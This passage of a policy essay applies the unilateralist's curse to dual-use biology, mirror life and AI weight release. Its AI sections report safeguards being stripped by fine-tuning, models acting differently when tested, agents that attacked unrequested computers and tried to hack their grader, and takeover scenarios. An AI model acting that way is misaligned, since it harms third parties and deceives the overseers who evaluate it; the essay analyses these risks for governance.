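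Bostrom and colleagues probably overstate Rotblat's part when they credit his later disclosure with triggering the British bomb project. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham worked out independently that a bomb was feasible, and their memorandum of March 1940 persuaded the British government to look into it. When several people will reach a finding within months, one person's silence delays it only briefly, so disclosing it does little harm.

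Consulting more widely might not have changed Rotblat's mind, because many other physicists shared his fear of a German bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, and came to think he had also underestimated the chance that the United States would use them offensively.

The staff of *The Progressive* were closer to being decisive in 1979, because the governments that knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb had kept it secret for decades. The staff accepted that their article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but judged that weakening nuclear secrecy justified that risk. They sent a draft to the US Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government obtained a court order that blocked publication for about six months. Then a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur with much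 of the same information, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November.

By then the lawsuit, which was meant to contain a data hazard, had created an attention hazard by making a small magazine's article famous. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat or the magazine made the wrong choice.

### Virus papers and the editors who judged them

An Australian team trying to develop a contraceptive to control plagues of mice accidentally made the mousepox virus much deadlier to mice. After taking advice from defence officials and others, the team decided that people ought to know what the technology could do, and published the finding in 2001. A year later a team in New York reported that it had synthesised poliovirus. The Pentagon had partly funded the work, and the researchers saw the paper partly as a warning. Some members of the US Congress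 criticised *Science*, the journal that published it.

Both teams had a reasonable aim, but they could not warn people about a new capability without revealing that it existed. In a joint statement in February 2003, a group of journal editors and scientists agreed that an editor might sometimes conclude that publishing such a paper would do more harm than good, and should then ask for changes or reject it.

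The statement left each journal to judge for itself, so the unilateralist's curse remained, with publication now depending on the least worried editor instead of the least worried author. If each journal wrongly approves a harmful paper 16% of the time, and the authors can submit it to five journals in turn, it will be published 58% of the time, the same as if five scientists could each publish it alone.

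The next big dispute involved Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, which by 2011 had each made a laboratory form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Both scientists believed the work would help others watch for dangerous strains in nature. Fouchier described his result at a conference that September, before anyone outside had reviewed the paper for security.

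In December the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details. Two months later, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of whom worked on influenza, recommended publishing both papers in full. The American board then reviewed revised versions and changed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June 2012.

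How much a vote of twelve to six should count depends on how often each member is right. Suppose good and harmful papers were equally common and the members judged independently. If each member were right 84% of the time, a six-vote margin would make the odds that the paper was good more than 20,000 to one. If each were right 60% of the time, the odds would be only 11 to one, and publication would be a mistake if the possible harm was more than 11 times the possible benefit. The members had also heard the same briefings, so their votes were less independent and the evidence is weaker still.

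Armstrong criticises flu researchers for relying on internal reviews, reviewers with closely aligned priorities, and general arguments about the importance of knowledge when they answered their critics. He argues that these methods suit ordinary research but were not designed for a small chance of a catastrophe. The early disagreement between the two panels supports him, because a board that included security specialists and a meeting made up mostly of flu researchers drew opposite conclusions about the same work.

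The researchers also voluntarily paused their experiments. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause ended in January 2013, a month before the US government released new rules. The pause gave governments time to respond, but it began only after both teams had their results.

### Horsepox and the third journal

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) examined the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no longer circulates, as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse. Lewis worried that one scientist out of a hundred might pursue research that should be left alone. If each of a hundred scientists has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 63%.

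Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta made the horsepox virus with money from Tonix, an American drug company. Pandora Report (2024) says they wanted to show that it could be done, develop a virus that attacks cancer, and find a possible smallpox vaccine. Tonix's head, Seth Lederman, wanted a new and safer vaccine, according to Michigan Public (2018). Critics feared that publishing the methods might help someone recreate smallpox.

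The timeline in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) shows that journal editors could decide only whether to publish the details of the synthesis, because the news that it had worked was public ten months before the paper. Evans first discussed the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and Tonix issued a press release the following March. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

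In principle, the third journal could have learned from the first two journals' refusals. If each journal's judgement is right 84% of the time, then after two refusals and one favourable opinion, the odds are 5.3 to one that a paper is harmful. But leading journals reject most of the papers they receive, often for lack of novelty, so a rejection is poor evidence of danger unless the editors give their reasons. Authors could declare any earlier refusal on security grounds, and journals could require them to.

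Experts still disagree about how much harm the paper did. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* (DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall) concluded that such experiments would remain technically challenging after publication, which limits who could misuse them. The effect of Evans's work on other scientists may matter more, because the first team to act alone can make the next team's work seem normal. It caused an outcry, but hardly anyone seemed to notice when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised another relative of smallpox (Koblentz 2020, *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*).

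Lewis's diagnosis fits only if other scientists considered the experiment and declined because of the danger. Most may have had no use for horsepox. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, described the virus as the largest anyone had assembled, so few others may have been able to make it. Tonix also hoped for a product to sell, so private gain played a part alongside any honest mistake, as it did with Austin's rabbits.

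### Two fields that stopped early

The pause in recombinant DNA research grew out of a question about an experiment that the American biochemist Paul Berg was planning in 1971. He intended to combine genetic material from different sources, and a scientist at another laboratory asked whether the result might be dangerous. Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers publicly asked laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to its risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

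The pause worked partly because the scientists who asked for it were among those best able to do the experiments it covered, few laboratories had mastered the technique, and everyone expected the pause to end. But most of the people at Asilomar wanted to get back to work, and the organisers kept deliberate misuse off the agenda. The meeting is therefore better evidence that scientists can coordinate than that they will choose the right level of caution.

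Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. It doesn't exist, but until recently some scientists were trying to create it. Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was working towards mirror cells when biosecurity experts asked her team what would happen if one escaped or infected a person. The team had not considered the question, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

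Dozens of specialists then spent months studying the danger, and in December 2024 they called on scientists not to create mirror bacteria. They feared that natural defences might fail to stop such bacteria from spreading through people, animals and plants. The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* quotes researchers who had looked forward to the field's success but changed their minds. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the specialists do not believe anybody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

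Their belief is hard to check, but restraint requires little sacrifice at this stage. The Congressional Research Service describes substantial technical barriers, so probably no one could go ahead today. That will change as related techniques improve, and agreeing on a rule is much easier before anyone has a result to defend.

The scientists could not warn people about mirror bacteria without spreading an idea hazard themselves. They had a good reason to do it, because the people most likely to create the bacteria were honest researchers who hadn't noticed the danger and would have carried on if nobody had told them. Rotblat's silence in 1939 likewise could not restrain anyone who didn't know what he knew.

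### The rules in 2026

Governments have started to turn some of these concerns into rules. In May 2025 the White House ordered a new policy on dangerous pathogen research, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July 2026, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. The definition covers creating mirror organisms, and the harms include information hazards.

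Borderline projects need two reviews. A panel at the researcher's institution, with at least five members who have no conflict of interest, weighs the risks and benefits. A single national body then makes a recommendation. Its members must include experts in security, ethics and law enforcement as well as biology, so it should be less exposed to the problem Armstrong describes. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for life sciences for up to five years.

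The policy is much weaker on publication. It suggests that journals consider special review procedures, and that editors "could consider" reviewing some papers more strictly. It also exempts most purely computational research. Institutions that receive federal money must report their privately funded work of this kind, but for those that receive none, the policy is only a strong recommendation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the United States has no overarching law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. The policy bars federal funding for recreating an extinct virus, but a company could still fund a project like the horsepox one at an institution that receives no federal money.

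Many scientists think the policy reaches too far in other respects. ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, objects that the policy defines several kinds of research so broadly that stopping them would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch favours stricter controls, but he says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Its effect depends largely on the guidance that federal agencies write. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the date for implementing the policy.

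The rules that grew out of the Asilomar meeting are also due for replacement. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would extend them from recombinant DNA to all biological hazards and cut the paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period closed in October.

No government had outlawed research on mirror life by September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes a biologist who says that nearly everyone opposes creating mirror life, but finds that preventing it is harder than one might expect. One difficulty is deciding which research to stop, because mirror molecules might lead to better medicines. A brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, published by UNU, rates the risks of these molecules as low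 and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, so a useful rule has to stop the work somewhere between the two. The National Academies held a workshop on how to govern the milestones on the way to mirror life.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger action by governments. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that American policymakers begin work on laws and treaties at the same time, because these take so long. Voluntary commitments will probably hold while nobody can make mirror bacteria, but once several laboratories can, a single laboratory that never signed will be enough to defeat the commitments' purpose.

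### Whom to ask, and when

The two pauses suggest that a scientist should consult before starting the work. Berg and Adamala faced an awkward question when they had little to lose by stopping, but Fouchier had a finished result and a conference talk to give. Evans also had a sponsor with shareholders. Once a result exists, every member of the laboratory may be able to disclose it.

The scientist should also **ask people who don't share her incentives**. Other researchers in the field may favor publishing the finding because they want the same freedom for their own work. Security specialists tend to favor withholding it, because people may blame them for a paper that helps an attacker but rarely for a useful paper that never appears. A panel needs members from both groups, and each member should write down a view before hearing the others.

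Lastly, she can **disclose in stages**, stopping at any point. She might first tell the people who could build a defence, then publish the general conclusion, and release the details only if there is still a good reason to. The American board proposed something like this for the flu papers in 2011, but nobody had a working system for giving the details only to people who needed them, so the practical choice was between publishing everything and publishing too little for other scientists to use. To avoid the same choice in the next dispute, somebody has to build such a system beforehand.

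Any of these steps can go wrong. Consulting, for example, can itself spread the hazard, which limits how many people to ask. Suppose only one scientist has a finding, and her impression of it is favourable. Such impressions are right 75% of the time, and good and harmful findings are equally common. Publishing a good finding is worth 1, and publishing a harmful one is worth −10. On her own judgement, she should stay silent. She could instead consult colleagues whose judgements are independent and as accurate as hers, and publish only if the combined evidence justifies it. But each colleague has a 2% chance of making the finding public regardless. The results are as follows.

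| Colleagues asked | Average value if nobody leaks | Chance of a leak | Average value allowing for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | +0.27 | 4% | +0.19 |
| 6 | +0.53 | 11% | +0.27 |
| 10 | +0.64 | 18% | +0.20 |
| 20 | +0.73 | 33% | −0.09 |

In this example, asking six colleagues is best, and asking twenty is worse than asking nobody. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but the first few opinions help far more than later ones, while each extra person adds about the same risk of a leak. Asking about a planned experiment is usually safer than asking about a result because there are no data to leak, though the idea may still be dangerous.

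Withholding papers can also give a secret away. By 1940 American physicists had finally agreed to hold back their work on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading scientists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that a bomb project was under way, and wrote to Stalin about it. A sudden gap in a busy field is hard to hide, though this one might have attracted less notice if the physicists had kept publishing harmless results.

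Someone who dislikes the advice they get may ignore it or try another journal. Joliot-Curie rejected Szilard's request not to publish, and the horsepox paper appeared in a third journal after two had rejected it. *The Progressive* asked the government only to check its facts and did not intend to let it decide whether to publish. Funders have more power than editors because they can make consultation a condition of funding, before there is a paper to submit elsewhere.

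### The case for publishing

Defenders need information too. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports on work that may make mirror organisms detectable. That work would be difficult if scientists could not discuss what to look for. But research on defence can also be risky. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, governments want more evidence before they regulate mirror life, yet some of the research that would supply it could make mirror life easier to create. The Centre proposes identifying the gaps in knowledge that researchers can fill safely.

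Whether openness helps depends largely on who can use the information first. A hospital can act on news of a dangerous strain within days, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer, so its developers may need the information before everyone else, which disclosure in stages can allow.

Caution also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 American projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the suspended work concerned antibodies. If one of these projects would have led to a better treatment, the patients who miss out will never know. Allen Segal, an officer of the microbiologists' society, argues in CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent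 illness.

The staff of *The Progressive* had a different argument for openness. They said secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. The same concern applies to biology. When a government funds a risky experiment and then classifies the result, it shields itself from criticism as well as protecting the public from misuse, and outsiders cannot tell which was the motive. This is a strong argument for disclosing that an experiment took place, who paid for it and who approved it, but a much weaker one for publishing the method.

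Refusing to publish also does not stop the work itself. If researchers expect journals to reject a dangerous paper, they may still do the experiment and tell nobody, and other laboratories may repeat it without knowing the risk. Biosecurity experts could ask Adamala's team about an escape because the team discussed its plans with them while it could still abandon the work.

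## Deciding whether to release an AI model's weights

Doing harm with a dangerous paper usually takes skill, but an AI model can supply much of that skill. The model's abilities lie in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, or publish them so that anyone can copy, run and alter the model. Of all the decisions AI developers make, publishing the weights comes closest to the theoretical model behind the unilateralist's curse.

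A single developer can publish a model's weights without anyone else's consent, and it cannot take them back. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025. By the time the paper was written, people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

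Publishing the weights also gives up most of the ways to prevent misuse. A company that sells access can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights can remove the filters and train the model a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that ten unrelated training examples were enough to break leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving such material out of the training data works better, because the model then has no dangerous knowledge to recover. But a user can still give the model the missing information and ask for help with it.

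Most users could not remove a model's safeguards themselves, but only one team has to do it and share the result. If 500 teams are able to, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that an unprotected version will appear is more than 99%. A developer should therefore judge a release by what the model can do after the most skilled attacker has modified it.

Cost still limits who can use a model once its weights are released. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Governments, companies and well-funded criminals can afford that more easily than a lone amateur.

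### From three developers to thirty

Suppose publishing a model with a certain capability would do more harm than good, and each developer that reaches this capability has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing. With $N$ such developers and independent errors, the chance that at least one publishes is $1-0.95^N$. The table also shows this chance when the developers share some or all of their error, assuming as before that errors follow a normal distribution.

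| Share of the error variance that is common | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| Half | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the number of independent developers rises from three to thirty, each would have to cut its own error rate from 5% to about 0.5% to keep the risk at 14%. The number tends to rise. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, so a capability that three companies have this year may be available to many more next year. One developer's restraint is then more likely to delay publication than to prevent it, though the delay still helps if defenders use the time.

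Real developers probably fall somewhere in the middle row because they use many of the same tests. Tse and colleagues describe two ways those tests could mislead everyone at once. Models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, and common evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

### Motives other than the common good

In this calculation, developers go wrong only through honest error, but real developers also have commercial motives. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that a company may give a model away to encourage adoption or to raise demand for its other products. Webster adds reasons that apply especially in China, where start-ups need to attract investors and staff, and a shortage of chips makes it hard to serve customers while training the next model. The Chinese state also benefits, because cheap open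 models spread Chinese technology abroad and put pressure on American companies' prices.

A developer with these motives resembles the factory owner, since it would be happy to have the customers without the misuse. Making it pay for the damage would give it a reason to be careful, but Tse and colleagues say responsibility is still unsettled when someone alters a published model to do harm. Other developers want openness for its own sake, because they think it spreads knowledge and power. They are closer to free drivers, and better evidence about the dangers might not change their minds. All three causes of excess can therefore contribute to the same release.

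Companies that keep their weights private also have mixed motives. A company that makes its money by selling access would keep the weights private even if its model were perfectly safe, so its restraint is much weaker evidence of danger than a physicist's silence in 1939. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic's caution with DeepSeek's lack of it. Anthropic judged in 2025 that its model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of a model that scored better on general benchmarks. But those benchmarks did not measure the weapons risk, and Anthropic, which sells access to its models, would probably have kept Opus 4's weights private anyway.

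### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

The first well-known attempt to hold back a language model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. The company feared that people would use the model's fluent text for spam and fake news. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, while looking for signs of misuse. In November it released the full model, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

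Meanwhile, others were trying to reproduce the model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had done so and would publish the result. He decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy. They argued that their work was easy to repeat, so withholding it would achieve little.

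OpenAI's caution therefore delayed the release of a model of that size by about six months, until somebody less worried built one. GPT-2 was weak by later standards and its release did no obvious great harm, so the graduates were probably right about that model. But their argument doesn't depend on the model being harmless, and developers have since applied it to far more capable models.

### When a second release adds little

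The modern version of the argument is about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as how much a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Under the best-shot rule, the argument is sound in principle, because a second model no more dangerous than the first adds no risk. But it holds only under certain conditions, and every developer can use it as an excuse.

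**The other weights must already be public.** A developer that merely expects a rival to publish should choose as though the rival will hold back, because only in that case does its own choice decide whether such a model becomes public. Otherwise two companies can each justify publishing by the other's expected release, and both publish a model that neither would have released alone. Even if the rival is certain to publish in six months, publishing now would leave defenders who need a year to prepare exposed for twelve months instead of six.

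The right comparison for a model being considered for open release is with other open models, because a closed model's filters and monitoring make it harder to misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the tests OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss-120b. On practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The similarity to other open models supports the excuse that comparable knowledge was already openly available, but it is concerning that the open models offered nearly the same knowledge as the closed model without its protections.

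Two models with equal scores can also differ in how much they cost to run and how easily an attacker can modify them. If the new model is much cheaper to run, it may give a dangerous capability to people who could not afford it before.

If each new model is 10% more capable than the best one already published, every developer can truthfully say that it has added little, but after eight releases capability will have more than doubled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this problem. Developers could avoid it by measuring each release against a fixed level of capability instead of against the last release, but they would have to agree on that level.

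How capable Moonshot's Kimi K3 looks at cyberattacks depends on which models it is compared with. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before its weights were due to be released (UK AISI / CAISI). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The most capable American models, which are closed, reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, reached step 11. K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models, but it got about 50% further than anything the public could already download.

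The two agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They called the results preliminary, and the simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than many real ones. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that publishing them would undermine most current safety policy, which relies on a few companies controlling access to their models.

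### The dispute of summer 2026

K3 also set off a political argument in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models. The options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and the later version of the letter lists far more signatories. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement that the company published.

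Both sides agree that releasing weights is irreversible. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei writes that weights "cannot be withdrawn" and that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use.

They also largely agree about competition. The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and stop a few companies from controlling an important technology. Amodei accepts that open models strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He says he has never advocated banning open weights. He writes that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about criminals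 or hostile governments.

Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, nevertheless accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The same suspicion could apply to some of the signatories, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run open models. Since both sides have money at stake, their motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

The signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about whether wide access to models helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find and fix weaknesses that a single company would miss. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that someone may steal them. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example is biology, where a capable model might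 help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Both could be right about different dangers. The signatories' argument comes from software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often send a fix to every user, but nobody can do the same for people's immune systems. Even for software, defenders could get much of the benefit if developers gave them access before publishing the weights. But someone would have to choose which defenders to trust, and those left out would be the ones who gain most from open weights.

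The two sides also disagree about whether to wait for evidence of harm. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed. (An alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) Waiting for demonstrated harm may be reasonable when a maker can recall its product. But harm from published weights would be demonstrated too late to stop the release, as the signatories' own account of irreversibility implies. Amodei is therefore more convincing on this point, though tests will settle less than he hopes. They can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how fast a health service could respond, so someone will still have to judge whether the release is worth the risk.

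### Taking the decision away from one developer

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model becomes more widely available as its developer shows that wider access is safe. Most models could stay fully open. If a model is above a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its medical data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't copy it.

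Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must hold back a red one. They recommend a lower threshold of dangerous capability for open models than for closed ones, because controls added after the weights are published can't reduce the risk. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

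Releasing a model in stages lets a developer learn from early users while it can still change its mind. But in these schemes the final step may still be the developer's decision. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement that weighs the model's capabilities, its likely users and their circumstances against society's ability to cope. They accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. If nine developers put a model in the red zone and a tenth puts an equivalent one in the green zone, the tenth decides for everyone. So tiers reduce the unilateralist's curse only if developers share a threshold or somebody else assigns the tier.

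An outside tester could do that. Suppose a tester catches four out of five harmful models, even among those their developers misjudged. Each developer's chance of wrongly publishing then falls from 5% to 1%, and with ten independent developers, the chance that at least one wrongly publishes falls from 40% to just under 10%. If three of the ten skip the test, the chance is 20%. The tester also needs the power to stop a release. The British and American agencies reported on Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but Moonshot remained free to publish them.

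Some developers have recently chosen to be more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax found its new model, M4, could break published encryption schemes and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax restricted some of the model's capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them to a small number of Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek has announced stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. These steps make an accident less likely, but a company can abandon a voluntary policy when a rival gains an advantage. MiniMax's plan also excludes foreign defenders, who may need to protect the same kinds of software.

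### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both open and closed models that are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Tse and colleagues explain that, under the accompanying code of practice, developers of such models have to evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Someone who substantially alters a published model can also become responsible for it. The code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict a model's access to the European market.

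The code still lets each company define how much risk it will accept, and the Commission cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A company with many European customers has a strong reason to comply, but a company outside Europe that gives its weights away and earns little in Europe has less to lose.

No US federal law requires developers to pass a safety test before publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues note that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the major American laboratories to test models before release, but these do not cover foreign developers that have not signed one. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written after the July letter, describes the US government as still weighing restrictions on Chinese models.

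China has more direct control over its developers than either. Webster has no doubt that its government could stop them from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider models like Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and security, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them. A national standards committee recommends, but does not require, that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and warn users about risks.

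China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), citing an account linked to the state broadcaster, reports that the draft covers models with more than 2 trillion parameters, models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and those among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. But open-source releases would get an automatic licence, and technology that is already public would fall outside the rules. The government would keep some control, because the draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data". For most other models, a company could publish the weights as soon as it had reported the release, although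 publishing is the only form of export that nobody can reverse.

None of these arrangements reliably binds the least cautious developer, and that developer matters most. Suppose nine out of ten developers each have a 2% chance of wrongly publishing a harmful model, and the tenth has a 32% chance. The average is 5%, as before, but the chance that somebody publishes is 43%. A rule that ensured the nine careful developers never made this mistake would lower that chance only to 32%, while one that made the tenth as careful as the others would lower it to 18%.

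As with pathogens and aerosols, national rules leave the decision to the most permissive country that has a capable developer. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation to prevent the use of AI to make biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

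## Deciding whether to build or to stop when rivals may go on

A developer that never publishes its model's weights can still endanger everyone if it loses control of the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most extreme version of this claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot choose the goals an AI system acquires in training. They think a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at almost everything, would very probably have goals that conflict with human survival, and that people would lose the conflict.

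The book's title describes a best-shot bad. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause the harm, the precautions of all other developers can't prevent it, and the world's safety depends entirely on the least careful developer able to build one.

### Whether one system is enough

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of building AI depends on how carefully a developer trains a system, how well the developer can see what the system is doing, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, there is reason to doubt that every developer would fail, but the least careful developer still matters most.

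A stronger objection is that other AI systems could contain the one that goes wrong. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks an AI would have to evade monitoring by other AI agents for long enough to cause havoc, perhaps with biological weapons or by convincing governments that they were under nuclear attack. He sees no realistic path to human extinction for at least three years.

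Containment would greatly reduce the risk. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 40%, the same as if each had a 5% chance of wrongly publishing one. If defenders independently contain nine out of ten such systems, the chance that at least one gets past them is only 5%. That figure depends on the defences failing independently. A system more capable than all the defenders might defeat every one of them for the same reason, which would return the risk to 40%.

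A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face offers a little evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes how a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a best-shot bad even though most people would survive it, so the case for restraint doesn't depend on accepting the claim in the book's title.

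Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The unilateralist's curse arises from such wide disagreement.

### A race in which nobody is mistaken

A developer may build a dangerous system out of optimism, but it may also be very worried and build the system because it expects a rival to do so anyway and would rather come first. One can tell these motives apart by asking what the developer would do if every rival verifiably stopped, since a developer that was only racing would stop too, while an optimist would carry on.

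Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping. One is that authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI, which is a reason to race. Another is his belief that AI can be built safely, an estimate that may be too optimistic. The third, the great benefits of AI, would remain even if there were no rivals.

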